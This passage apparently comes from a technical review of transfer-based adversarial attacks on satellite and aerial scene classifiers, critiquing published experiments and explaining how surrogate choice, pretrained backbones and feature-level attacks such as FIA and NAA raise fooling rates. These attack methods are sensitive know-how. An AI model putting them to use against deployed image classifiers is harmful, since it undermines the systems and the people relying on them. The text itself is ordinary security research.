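- On a scale from 0 to 1, a sign step of 1 would push every colour value with a nonzero gradient to its minimum or maximum. The published adversarial images look almost unchanged, so this can't be right.
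- On a scale from 0 to 255, it would be a single grey level.
- Many programs standardise images first, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. With the usual ImageNet constants, one unit would then be about 57 grey levels.

The third possibility may be easier to miss than it sounds, because the size of the change also depends on the step rule. Mixup-Attack divides the gradient by its largest entry instead of taking its sign, so most values move by less than α. For example, with gradient entries (10, 2, −1, 0.5) and α = 4, the sign step changes the values by (4, 4, −4, 4), an average size of 4. The rescaled step changes them by (4, 0.8, −0.4, 0.2), an average size of 1.35.

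The difference is larger in a real image. If the gradient entries of a 256×256 colour image followed a bell curve, the largest of the 196,608 entries would be nearly six times the average in magnitude. A rescaled step would then move values, on average, only about one-sixth as far as a sign step. Real gradients often contain more extreme entries, which would reduce the fraction further.

Xu and Ghamisi's formulas use sign steps for FGSM and I-FGSM and rescaled steps for their own attacks, but they seem to have used rescaled steps throughout. They write that all methods use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute entry. Also, when they removed the feature loss and momentum from Mixup-Attack, its success rates from ResNet18 to Inception-v3 were 31.71% on UCM and 56.40% on AID, the same as I-FGSM's to two decimal places. This would follow if the two attacks used the same step rule, though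 Xu and Ghamisi may have reused the I-FGSM result. If they did run the attacks as printed, I-FGSM changed the images much more than Mixup-Attack did, and their comparison understates Mixup-Attack's advantage.

Xu and Ghamisi released the images that Mixcut-Attack produced on ResNet18, so anyone can check how much the pixel values changed by subtracting the clean versions. The measurement should use saved files, because an ordinary 8-bit image stores whole grey levels and rounds away any change smaller than half a level.

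### Sampling error

A success rate measured on *n* images has an approximate 95% margin of error of

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the measured rate. The margin is widest at 50%. For a conditional rate, *n* is the number of images that the victim classified correctly.

| Experiment | Test images | Margin at a 50% rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Ghamisi, AID | 5,000 | ±1.4 |
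| Xu and Ghamisi, UCM | 1,050 | ±3.0 |
| Peng and colleagues, NWPU-RESISC45 | about 450 | ±4.6 |
| Peng and colleagues, AID | about 300 | ±5.7 |
| Peng and colleagues, UCM | about 210 | ±6.8 |

The last three sample sizes are inferred from the published percentages. Nearly all of Peng and colleagues' AID rates are multiples of 1/300, and their UCM and NWPU-RESISC45 rates are multiples of 1/210 and 1/450. These denominators correspond to ten images per class in each dataset.

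These margins apply to one rate at a time. Two attacks usually run on the same images, and a paired comparison uses that fact. McNemar's test ignores the images on which both attacks succeed or both fail. If *b* images fool the victim only under attack A, and *c* only under attack B, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and an absolute value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

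Suppose attack A fools the victim on 546 of 1,050 images (52%) and attack B on 525 (50%). If the attacks mostly succeed on the same images, with *b* = 41 fooled only by A and *c* = 20 only by B, then *z* = 2.7 and A is very likely better. If their successes overlap less, with *b* = 221 and *c* = 200, then *z* = 1.0 and the gap could easily be chance. The percentages are the same in both cases, so readers can't run this test unless the authors release the result for each image.

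Occasionally the percentages alone are enough to tell whether a difference is significant. On AID, DMFAA fooled the VGG victim at a rate of 96.67%, and SFCoT, an earlier attack that transforms images in both space and frequency, reached 95.33%. Out of 300 images, that is 290 against 286. The case most favorable to DMFAA is that it succeeded on every image that SFCoT did, plus four more. Even then, an exact version of the test gives a *p*-value of 0.125, so the difference is not significant however the successes are distributed.

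Testing 300 images on 13 networks produces 3,900 results, but they are not independent, because a scene that lies close to one network's decision boundary may lie close to several others'. Averaging over many victim networks therefore reduces the uncertainty in the transfer rate less than 3,900 independent trials would.

These calculations also leave out variation between training runs. Retraining a network from a different random seed gives it different weights, so an attack may work better or worse when that network is the surrogate or the victim. Xu and Ghamisi give one rate for each pair of networks, with no spread over repeated training, and Peng and colleagues do the same. If retraining changed the rate with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the margin for a single run on 5,000 images would be about ±6 points instead of ±1.4, and adding more test images would hardly reduce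 it. Demontis and colleagues avoided this problem in their digit experiments by training both surrogate and victim afresh in each of ten repetitions.

### Comparing attacks on equal terms

An attack can also appear better than its rivals because it used a different surrogate. Peng and colleagues made DMFAA's perturbations on a ResNet-50 that had learned partly from a Mamba network, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The rival attacks used an ordinary ResNet-50. DMFAA's average on AID was 3.5 points above the next best attack, but in the same paper, changing only the surrogate raised the average of a standard momentum attack by about 8 points. The whole lead on AID could therefore come from the surrogate. Running every attack on both surrogates would separate the effect of the attack from that of the surrogate.

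Tuning an attack on networks that are also used to report its results inflates transfer rates too. Xu and Ghamisi chose the weight of the classification loss in their attacks by comparing success rates from ResNet18 to Inception-v3, then included that pair in their main results. They tuned only one setting this way, on one of 32 transfer pairs, so the effect on their overall conclusion is probably small, but it would be larger for an attack with many settings. Tuning on a separate set of victim networks and images, then fixing the settings before the final test, avoids the problem.

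Weak baselines can make any new method look good. Xu and Ghamisi compared their attacks with FGSM, I-FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and two other methods, none of which was designed for transfer. They showed that Mixup-Attack beats ordinary attacks, but not that it beats other ways of improving transfer, such as randomly resizing the image before computing each gradient.

The victim's error rate under random noise of the same size is also useful. With FGSM on AID, the raw rate against ResNet101 ranges from 14.68% to 29.36% depending on the surrogate. Against Inception-v3, it stays between 31.76% and 38.58% for all four surrogates, even though Inception-v3 misclassifies only 7.02% of the clean images. The surrogate makes so little difference here that Inception-v3 may simply be fragile to any disturbance of this size, which a test with random noise would help check.

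A noise test would check that directly, but the noise has to resemble the perturbation. Mei and colleagues ranked AID classifiers under several kinds of noise, and the ranking depended on which kind they used. A vision transformer was the most robust to Gaussian noise, while ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet, was the most robust to another form of random noise. For a sign-based attack, the natural control is to raise or lower each colour value by ε at random. For a rescaled attack, the experimenter can shuffle the perturbation's values across the image, which keeps their sizes but destroys the pattern.

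### What happened when researchers equalised the conditions

Researchers have complained about unfair comparisons of attacks for years. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) tested three attacks on VGG and Inception networks, with deliberately strong settings and the same limit on pixel changes. Later, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* found that earlier evaluations had compared methods unfairly and used too narrow a range of surrogates and victims, and introduced a benchmark of more than 30 methods on ten networks.

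DI (also called DIM), an early input-transformation attack, resizes and pads the image at random before computing each gradient. Many later attacks average the gradients of several transformed copies, which takes more computation at each step. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the competing methods the same number of copies, and DI beat all the later ones they tested by a large margin. Much of the apparent progress had come from averaging more gradients. The updated version, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), tests 23 attacks against 11 defences, including Google's commercial image-recognition service.

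Wang and colleagues' more recent results partly agree. Their benchmark gives each attack the same budget and number of steps, but not the same number of gradients per step. The table below shows their raw rates averaged over three CNN victims (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and over four transformer victims, excluding the surrogate.

| Attack | CNN victims (%) | Transformer victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
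| FGSM | 45.2 | 16.0 |
| I-FGSM | 29.3 | 12.3 |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| VMI-FGSM (momentum, with gradients from nearby points) | 65.0 | 46.7 |
| DIM | 64.8 | 40.5 |
| DEM (DIM with several copies) | 91.1 | 65.3 |
| DeCoWA (random warping) | 96.9 | 70.5 |
| L2T (learned combinations of transformations) | 93.3 | 79.6 |

Using several copies raised DIM's rate on CNNs from 64.8% to 91.1%. Of the 15 input-transformation attacks that Wang and colleagues list after DEM, eight failed to beat DEM's overall average. Among gradient-based attacks, 10 of the 21 listed after VMI-FGSM fell short of VMI-FGSM's average. The best newer methods improved on both DEM and VMI-FGSM, but it is unknown how much of their lead would remain if all the methods used the same number of gradients.

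These benchmarks use everyday photographs, so their rankings may not hold for overhead images. The methodological flaws they exposed don't depend on the kind of image.

### Averages that hide the pattern

Many papers summarise an attack by its average success rate over all the networks tested, sometimes including the surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' results, the averages for FGSM and I-FGSM are 30.3% and 27.7% with the surrogate included, and 28.7% and 21.7% without it. Excluding the surrogate widens the gap from 2.6 to 7 percentage points because I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time, which raises its overall average.

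The mix of victims also affects the overall average. In the table above, DeCoWA is ahead of L2T on CNNs but well behind it on transformers, so which method has the higher average would depend on how many of each the experimenter included. Separating victims by architecture also changes how DMFAA's results should be interpreted. Here the CNN column covers the five ordinary CNNs other than ResNet-50, and the last column covers four transformer-based victims and two Mamba networks. CLIP's ResNet-50 is in neither group because its training was so different.

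| Dataset | Attack | Other CNNs (%) | Transformers and Mamba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID | SFCoT | 93.8 | 68.9 |
| AID | DMFAA | 93.7 | 77.3 |
| UCM | SFCoT | 87.3 | 43.5 |
| UCM | DMFAA | 82.8 | 64.3 |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | SFCoT | 88.6 | 59.3 |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | DMFAA | 93.5 | 86.1 |

Peng and colleagues report that DMFAA beats the best earlier attack on all three datasets, by an average of 3.5, 7.5 and 13.1 points. For transfer between CNNs, it matches SFCoT on AID, does worse on UCM and does better on NWPU-RESISC45. It is consistently better only against networks with a different architecture, the kind of transfer that the Mamba-trained surrogate was meant to improve.

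### How visible the perturbation is

Two perturbations with the same pixel budget can differ in how visible they are. A change of 8 grey levels is easier to notice on calm water than in a dense suburb, and a smooth patch of colour looks different from fine grain. Petrov and Hospedales therefore also reported structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows and equals 1 when the images are identical. LPIPS, a newer measure, compares the features a trained network computes from each image, and a lower score means the images are more alike. These measures matter most for attacks that imitate fog without a pixel budget.

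The standard versions of LPIPS use AlexNet or VGG features, so an attack on the features of one of those networks may raise the score directly, regardless of what a person would see. Its designers also fitted it to human judgements of everyday photographs, so it may be less reliable for remote sensing images.

SSIM can reveal when a perturbation is larger than the stated budget. Peng and colleagues give a limit of 16 and report average SSIM scores of 0.14 to 0.16 for DMFAA, which they describe as imperceptible, though they later acknowledge that people can see some of the changes. Consider a perfectly flat grey patch in which the attacker raises half the pixels by 16 and lowers the other half by 16. With SSIM's standard constants, the score is about

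$$\frac{58.5}{16^2 + 58.5} \approx 0.19$$

where 58.5 is a constant that keeps the ratio stable in flat areas. Texture in the image would normally raise the score. An average of 0.15 over real scenes is therefore surprisingly low for a limit of 16, unless the perturbation systematically cancels the image's own texture. The calculation of SSIM may have been non-standard, or the pixels may have moved further than 16. The attack takes 30 steps of size 1, so it could move a pixel by 30 if the code did not enforce the limit. Peng and colleagues' other attacks have scores of 0.14 to 0.23, so the problem, whatever it is, probably affects the whole comparison.

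### A reporting checklist

A paper on transfer between scene classifiers should give:

- the conditional success rate, together with the raw rate and each victim's clean accuracy;
- ε and α on the 0–255 scale, the number of steps, the step rule, and whether the code enforces ε after every step;
- the average change per pixel in the saved images, with SSIM or LPIPS;
- the number of test images, margins of error, and a file showing which images fooled which victim;
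- the spread over several training runs of both surrogate and victim;
- the victim's error under random noise of matching size;
- results for recent transfer attacks on the same surrogate, with the same number of gradients per step;
- the networks and images used for tuning, none of which should appear in the final results;
- separate averages for CNNs and other architectures, without the surrogate.

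## How the choice of surrogate, victim and training data changes transfer

An attacker who can't see the victim model can still choose the surrogate, and that choice can affect transfer as much as the choice of attack. In Xu and Ghamisi's experiments with I-FGSM on AID, changing only the surrogate raised the average transfer rate from 38% to 66%. The victim's design and the training data of both networks also affect transfer, but researchers have only partly separated these effects.

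### Four surrogates under one attack

The table gives the raw success rates of I-FGSM on AID, in percent, with one column per surrogate. Dashes mark the white-box cases, in which the attack succeeded on at least 99.5% of images.

| Victim | Errors on clean images | AlexNet | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | RegNetX-400MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 10.26 | – | 47.80 | 41.42 | 27.94 |
| VGG16 | 10.00 | 54.82 | 71.18 | 63.20 | 44.08 |
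| Inception-v3 | 7.02 | 61.28 | 56.40 | 51.94 | 43.16 |
| ResNet18 | 5.24 | 54.34 | – | 74.58 | 36.08 |
| ResNet101 | 7.08 | 45.22 | 69.02 | 62.06 | 38.94 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.50 | 45.80 | 75.92 | – | 34.48 |
| DenseNet201 | 3.70 | 36.92 | 71.64 | 73.94 | 28.60 |
| RegNetX-400MF | 5.62 | 50.96 | 56.06 | 51.22 | – |
| RegNetX-16GF | 4.16 | 34.98 | 60.48 | 56.20 | 36.04 |
| Average over the five victims that never served as surrogates | | 46.6 | 65.7 | 61.5 | 38.2 |

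RegNetX-400MF is the weakest surrogate, although I-FGSM fooled it as easily as the others. The four surrogates rank in the same order under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Mei and colleagues found that perturbations from lightweight networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet also transferred less well, although these networks were easier to fool in white-box attacks. RegNetX-400MF is also small, so its size may explain its weak transfer, but nobody has tested this by training RegNets of several sizes as surrogates.

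Perturbations do not always transfer best between models of the same family. Those made on ResNet18 fooled the DenseNets and VGG16 more often than ResNet101, even after correcting for errors on clean images. RegNetX-16GF was far more vulnerable to perturbations made on ResNet18 (60.48%) than to those made on a smaller model from its own family (36.04%).

Adversarial examples transfer better when the surrogate and victim belong to the same family, once the general strength of each surrogate is taken into account. ResNet18 outperforms DenseNet121 as a surrogate by 7.0 points when the victim is ResNet101, but trails it by 2.3 points when the victim is DenseNet201. Matching families therefore makes a difference of about 9 points here, much less than the gap between a strong surrogate and a weak one.

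Transfer between two networks can also depend heavily on which one is the surrogate. Between ResNet18 and DenseNet121, the success rates are similar in both directions, at 75.92% and 74.58%. But adversarial examples made on DenseNet121 fool RegNetX-400MF on 51.22% of images, while the rate in the other direction is 34.48%. Gradient alignment alone can't explain this difference, because the cosine between two networks' gradients at an image is the same in both directions. The victims may differ in how vulnerable they are, or RegNetX-400MF may have a bumpier loss surface, so that attacks made on it exploit weaknesses only it has.

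Mei and colleagues compared many more pairs, training 19 CNNs and four vision transformers on half of AID and using each network as both surrogate and victim. Perturbations transferred best between versions of the same design. For example, those made on ResNet-50 worked well on ResNet-18, -34, -101 and -152. Perturbations transferred poorly between CNNs and transformers in either direction. The wide range of designs makes the effect of architectural similarity easier to see than it is among Xu and Ghamisi's CNNs.

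Mei and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner attack had almost no effect on unseen networks, whereas in Xu and Ghamisi's tests it transferred almost as well as I-FGSM. Because the attack is designed to keep changes small, its transfer rate depends on how long the experimenter keeps running it after it has fooled the surrogate.

### Do deeper victims resist better?

Xu and Ghamisi conclude that deeper networks generally resist black-box attacks better. Their largest test used adversarial images that Mixcut-Attack made on ResNet18. The table shows how accurately other networks classified those images, ordered from smallest to largest within each family. ResNeXt splits each ResNet block into parallel groups of filters.

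| Family | Versions | Accuracy on UCM (%) | Accuracy on AID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 11, 16, 19 | 26.6, 19.5, 29.6 | 12.6, 13.5, 15.4 |
| ResNet | 50, 101 | 25.5, 28.1 | 6.2, 9.7 |
| ResNeXt | 50, 101 | 26.8, 33.5 | 11.8, 12.6 |
| DenseNet | 121, 169, 201 | 17.1, 25.9, 26.4 | 10.2, 9.7, 9.6 |
| RegNetX | 400MF, 8GF, 16GF | 27.3, 40.8, 34.9 | 19.2, 19.2, 13.3 |

The largest version did better than the smallest in all five families on UCM, but in only three on AID. Several of the UCM differences are small for a test of 1,050 images. The RegNet results provide little evidence about depth, because the three versions have almost the same number of blocks and differ mainly in width.

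The claim fails when the comparison includes AlexNet, the shallowest network in the study. In the I-FGSM results, AlexNet has the lowest error rate of any victim with each of the other three surrogates, even though it makes the most mistakes on clean images. Deeper victims do look safer when AlexNet is the surrogate, because its perturbations fooled ResNet101 less often than they fooled ResNet18. A simpler explanation is that perturbations transfer less well between networks that work very differently, such as AlexNet and the deeper networks, whichever is the surrogate.

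Mei and colleagues also found that larger versions of a design tended to resist transferred attacks better, but the second largest was usually the most robust. They suggest that the largest versions overfit their training data, but did not test this.

### Attackers without the victim's training data

Xu and Ghamisi trained the surrogate and the victim on the same images, which probably makes transfer easier. An attacker may instead have different images from the same source, as in Demontis and colleagues' digit experiments, or only images from another source.

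In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied attacks on classifiers that recognise individual targets in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which a moving sensor builds up from radar echoes. The operators of such systems guard their data closely, so the attacker trains the surrogate on computer-simulated radar images, while the victim is trained on real measurements.

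When the surrogate was also trained on real measurements, the best attack fooled eleven victims at an average rate of about 80%, with ε = 16. When it was trained on simulated data, the best average was about 40%. In the simulated case, the attacker also computed each perturbation on a simulated image and then added it to the matching real one, so the drop may come from the worse surrogate, the mismatch between the two images, or both. An attacker who has the actual satellite image to be altered would avoid the mismatch.

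Peng and Peng's group also tried to recover some of the loss without real measurements. They estimated how well a surrogate would transfer using a noisy copy of the simulated images, then modified the surrogate's architecture to raise that estimate. They report that this significantly improved several kinds of attack. The halving is a reason for caution about experiments with shared data, but the figure can't be assumed to hold for AID, because radar images of single targets differ greatly from colour photographs of whole scenes.

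### Shared pretrained networks

Scene classifiers often start from the same public ImageNet networks, even when their owners keep the satellite images secret. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who has such a network but no overhead images.

The victims were built from ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG11 and VGG19. Most of each network's ImageNet weights, called the backbone, were frozen. Only the final layer of the ResNets, or the last three layers of the VGGs, were retrained on half of UCM or AID. The attacker has the original public network but doesn't know what classes the victim has learned.

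The attack finds one perturbation δ that strongly activates a chosen neuron, meaning one of the values that the backbone passes to the final layers. It minimises

$$\big(t - \phi(x+\delta)\big)^2$$

averaged over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, where φ is the neuron's activation and *t* is a high target value, usually ten standard deviations above the neuron's mean. Every value of δ must stay within ε = 16. The attacker then adds the same δ to every satellite image. A stronger version activates 12 neurons at once, chosen because their activations are closely related.

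The next table gives each victim's accuracy under the 12-neuron attack, averaged over ten perturbations. A sibling is the other network in the same family, and the last column gives the average accuracy across the two surrogates from the other family.

| Dataset | Victim | Clean (%) | Surrogate has the same backbone (%) | Surrogate is the sibling (%) | Surrogate is from the other family (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
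| UCM | ResNet18 | 93.2 | 11.5 | 33.4 | 55.5 |
| UCM | ResNet50 | 94.5 | 14.4 | 39.0 | 62.6 |
| UCM | VGG11 | 90.8 | 28.3 | 33.4 | 42.0 |
| UCM | VGG19 | 91.3 | 16.8 | 34.7 | 65.9 |
| AID | ResNet18 | 89.7 | 5.4 | 19.8 | 40.3 |
| AID | ResNet50 | 90.4 | 6.8 | 20.0 | 40.3 |
| AID | VGG11 | 89.8 | 16.1 | 18.9 | 21.3 |
| AID | VGG19 | 87.4 | 8.9 | 24.1 | 47.5 |

In all eight rows, the attack did the most damage when the victim had the same backbone as the surrogate, less when it had a sibling backbone from the same family, and the least when its backbone came from the other family. Keeping the victim's training data secret therefore gives little protection if the attacker can guess which public network the victim is based on.

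The attack also worked on victims that didn't share the surrogate's backbone, including EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3. Bai and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 48 percentage points on UCM and 60 on AID in these cases, but the individual results in their table average only 39 and 54. They say these victims share no training with the surrogate, but they also say that all their victims were pretrained on ImageNet. The experiment therefore probably doesn't show whether the attack works on a network that was never trained on ImageNet.

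Two features of the design make the attack easier. The victims kept almost all the public weights, whereas fine-tuning the whole network might move a victim further from the surrogate. The perturbation was also fairly large, and the results include no random-noise control.

### The same networks on different datasets

Xu and Ghamisi used I-FGSM to generate adversarial examples on ResNet18 and tested them on Inception-v3. The attack succeeded on 31.71% of UCM images and 56.40% of AID images. Inception-v3's errors on clean images explain little of the difference between the datasets. If it still misclassified all of those images under attack, the success rates on the images it had originally classified correctly would be 29.1% and 53.1%.

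The difference isn't peculiar to that pair. Under Mixcut-Attack, all 15 networks other than the surrogate were less accurate on AID than on UCM, though for Inception-v3 the gap nearly disappears after correcting for clean errors. Several properties of the datasets could be responsible:

- **Similar classes.** AID has 30 classes to UCM's 21, and several closely resemble each other, so a small push may be enough to change the label.
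- **Image size.** At full size, an AID image has 5.5 times as many colour values to perturb. This would matter only if the networks received the images without shrinking them to a common size.
- **Training data.** Half of AID is 5,000 images, compared with 1,050 for UCM. Networks trained on more data may learn more similar patterns.
- **Variety.** AID mixes many countries, seasons and resolutions, which may leave more images close to a decision boundary.

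Bai and colleagues also found AID more vulnerable, and suggest that its classes are more varied or its features more complex. They made the perturbations without images from either dataset and used the same frozen backbones for both, yet accuracy under attack was lower on AID for every pairing in the table. Clean accuracy was only one to four points lower. The difference can therefore arise without a surrogate trained on AID, which suggests that it comes from the test images and the final layers that classify them. This may not explain the whole gap in Xu and Ghamisi's results, because their surrogates were trained on each dataset.

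A direct test would change one property at a time, for example by training on AID with only 21 classes and 1,050 images, all reduced to the size of UCM's images. No one has done this for transfer attacks.

White-box results may not be a reliable substitute for transfer experiments. In *Attack Selectivity of Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked three CNNs and found that adversarial examples were easier to make on UCM than on the other datasets, the reverse of the pattern in the transfer experiments. Fooling rates also varied greatly by network, with some over 80% but the rate for Inception-v1 (GoogLeNet) below 5%.

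### Ensembles and adversarially trained surrogates

No surrogate in the I-FGSM table is best against every victim. ResNet18 is the best surrogate against VGG16, ResNet101 and RegNetX-16GF, DenseNet121 is best against DenseNet201, and AlexNet is unexpectedly best against Inception-v3. An attacker who doesn't know the victim can reduce the risk of choosing a poor surrogate by attacking an ensemble, which means following the gradient of the summed losses of several surrogates. Liu and colleagues showed how much this can help on everyday photographs. Xu and Ghamisi cite that result but use one surrogate at a time, so the gain on scene classifiers remains to be measured.

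The surrogate can also be an adversarially trained network. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs this way on ImageNet. Their main comparison used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The attack used momentum and gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one, with ε = 16. The table shows the victims' average accuracy on 2,000 perturbed photographs.

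| Surrogates | Standard victims (%) | Adversarially trained victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88 | 48.09 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58 | 13.16 |

Adversarially trained surrogates were better by 6 points against standard victims and by 35 points against adversarially trained ones. The results for the two kinds of victim aren't directly comparable, because adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean photographs. The 6-point benefit is the relevant one for someone attacking an ordinary scene classifier.

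Awad and colleagues think adversarial training makes networks rely on features that many networks share. In a photograph of an ostrich, their adversarially trained DenseNet121 responded mainly to the head, body and legs, while the standard version responded mainly to the texture of the feathers and patches of background. A few such pictures can't establish the cause. The explanation may also not apply well to overhead images, because classes such as desert, forest and meadow have hardly any distinct objects and a classifier must recognise them largely by texture. The result does agree with Demontis and colleagues' finding that smoother, more strongly regularised models make better surrogates.

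An attacker can also improve a surrogate by changing how it passes gradients backwards. In their radar study, Peng and colleagues cite evidence that the activation functions and the balance between a block's layers and its shortcut strongly affect transfer. An attacker can also have the surrogate learn partly from a Mamba network, as DMFAA does.

### Which wrong label the victim chooses

Chen and colleagues found in 2020 that untargeted attacks cause some misclassifications more often than others, depending on how close together the classes are in the CNN's internal feature space. They call this attack selectivity.

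The distance to each decision boundary helps explain this. Let $s_y$ be the score that a network gives the true class and $s_j$ its score for some wrong class *j*. If the scores change in a straight line, the smallest budget that brings the two level is

$$\epsilon_j = \frac{s_y - s_j}{\lVert \nabla_x s_y - \nabla_x s_j\rVert_1}$$

Suppose a CNN scores an image of a medium residential area 2 lower for dense residential than for the true class, and 8 lower for beach. If each grey level of perturbation closes either gap by 0.5, the attacker needs a budget of 4 grey levels to reach dense residential and 16 to reach beach. An untargeted attack can stop at the nearest wrong class, so it will usually produce dense residential.

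This also shows why targeted attacks transfer less easily. Suppose a perturbation made on a surrogate has only 40% of the effect that a white-box attack would have on the victim. The attacker then needs a budget of 10 to change the prediction to dense residential, which is within the common limit of 16, but 40 to change it to beach. Other classes may also score higher than beach as the perturbation grows, and only an untargeted attack would count those predictions as successes.

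In experiments on everyday photographs, Liu and colleagues also found that untargeted examples transferred readily, but targeted ones made on a single surrogate almost never produced the chosen label on another network. Targeted examples made on an ensemble of surrogates transferred considerably better. Czaja and colleagues found a similar gap between untargeted and targeted patches on satellite images, even in white-box tests.

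*Targeted Universal Adversarial Examples for Remote Sensing* (Bai, Wang and Wen, 2022) proposes two targeted attacks on scene classifiers. They are "universal" in the sense that one perturbation works on many images, whereas Xu and Ghamisi use the word for adversarial images that fool many networks. The basic attack pushes images of any class towards one chosen label. The "source-targeted" attack is meant to do this only for images of a chosen class, for example causing airports to be classified as farmland without changing other predictions. Mei and colleagues list the work as white-box, so it shows that targeted universal attacks are possible on overhead images but not how well they transfer.

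Attack selectivity also complicates measuring targeted transfer. If the target class is dense residential, an untargeted attack may already cause many medium residential images to be classified as dense residential. Experimenters should therefore report results for each pair of true and target classes, and how often an untargeted attack of the same size produces the target class.

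## Attacks on internal features

A feature-level attack computes a loss on values inside the surrogate network, either alone or together with the loss on class scores that an ordinary attack uses. Both kinds of attack use the gradient of the loss to change the pixels. Xu and Ghamisi designed Mixup-Attack, a feature-level attack, for scene classification. Later attacks on overhead images use ideas from it or from FIA, which was developed for everyday photographs.

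### Why the loss moves inside the network

Let $f_k(x)$ be the features that layer *k* of the surrogate computes from image *x*. Many of these attacks look for a perturbation δ that solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L_{feat}\big(f_k(x+\delta)\big) + \beta\, J(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where *J* is the usual output loss and β sets its weight. With β = 0 the attacker ignores the class scores, and with a very large β the attack becomes an ordinary one.

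The gradient of the output loss with respect to the pixels is $A^{\top}u_s$, where $A$ is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the pixels and $u_s$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. $u_s$ comes from the surrogate's later layers and may be quite different in another network. A feature loss replaces $u_s$ with a vector $v$ that the attacker chooses. If $v$ depends less on the later layers, the attack has less opportunity to exploit flaws that only the surrogate has.

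Attackers commonly choose *v* in one of two ways. They can pull the features towards those of another image, so that *v* depends only on the two sets of features. This uses part of the perturbation budget on features that may not affect any classifier's decision. Alternatively, they can estimate which features matter to the surrogate and concentrate on those. This wastes less of the budget but brings back some information specific to the surrogate.

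The choice of layer involves a similar trade-off. First layers may be more alike across networks, but a disturbance there must survive all the later layers to change a label. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2025) cites evidence that perturbations computed from intermediate features often transfer best. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability With Intermediate Layer Feature Attack* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) also uses intermediate layers to attack radar images. Xu and Ghamisi attacked only the first pooling layer, so their results can't show whether a deeper layer would have worked better on scenes.

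### Weighting features by importance: FIA and NAA

The feature importance-aware attack (FIA, 2021) estimates which features support the true class. The attacker makes *N* copies of the image, blanks out a random set of pixels in each, and averages the gradient of the true class's score $s_y$ with respect to the features:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial s_y}{\partial f_k}\Big|_{x \odot M_n}$$

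Here $M_n$ is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel. After scaling $\bar g$ to length 1, the attacker changes the image to minimise

$$\sum_i \bar g_i\, f_{k,i}(x_{adv})$$

The attack suppresses features with positive weights, which support the true class, and strengthens features with negative weights, which count against it.

Masking destroys small details but leaves the layout of the scene mostly intact. If a feature matters only because of some accidental detail, its gradient changes between masked copies and tends to average out. A feature that supports the class in nearly every copy keeps a large weight.

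In a hypothetical example, two networks share three features, and raising each feature by one unit raises the victim's loss by 2, 2 and 1. The same changes alter the surrogate's loss by 5, 0 and −1 at the unaltered image, and by 3, 1.5 and 0 on average over masked copies. If the attacker can move the features a total distance of 1, following the surrogate's gradient at the unaltered image raises the victim's loss by 1.8, and following the averaged gradient raises it by 2.7. The largest possible increase is 3. Averaging helps only if it removes effects specific to the surrogate.

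The neuron attribution-based attack (NAA, 2022) measures importance differently. It fades the image in from black, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the feature:

$$A_j \approx \big(f_{k,j}(x) - f_{k,j}(0)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial s_y}{\partial f_{k,j}}\Big|_{\frac{m}{n}x}$$

In its basic form, the attack then lowers the total of these attributions.

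Averaging the gradient along the path from the black image to the real one accounts for a feature whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a "runway edge" feature rises steadily from 0 in the black image to 4 in the real one, and the airport score rises by the same amount until the feature reaches 1, then stays flat. The gradient at the real image is zero, so using it as the weight would make the feature appear irrelevant. Along the path, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter and 0 afterwards, which averages 0.25. Multiplying this by the feature's total change of 4 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the feature's contribution to the score.

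In *Distillation-Based Cross-Model Transferable Adversarial Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, Peng, Zhou and Wu tested both methods on overhead images. The table shows raw success rates averaged over five victim CNNs: ResNet18, DenseNet161, VGG, MobileNet and EfficientNet-B0. All the attacks used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. BFA is a 2024 attack that targets features to which the surrogate is insensitive.

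| Attack | AID (%) | UCM (%) | NWPU-RESISC45 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack on the output | 62.5 | 52.7 | 52.0 |
| FIA | 79.7 | 73.5 | 77.3 |
| NAA | 79.8 | 63.5 | 74.3 |
| BFA | 91.8 | 85.8 | 87.9 |

FIA beat the momentum attack by 17 to 25 percentage points. NAA uses a more elaborate measure of importance than FIA but did no better, and on UCM it did 10 points worse.

However, the momentum attack looks weaker than it should. It fooled its own surrogate on only 92%, 85% and 77% of the images in the three datasets, and PGD did so on only 81%, 83% and 59%. By comparison, Xu and Ghamisi's five-step I-FGSM fooled every AID surrogate on at least 99.5% of images. The settings may have weakened the simpler attacks, in which case part of FIA's lead comes from weak baselines.

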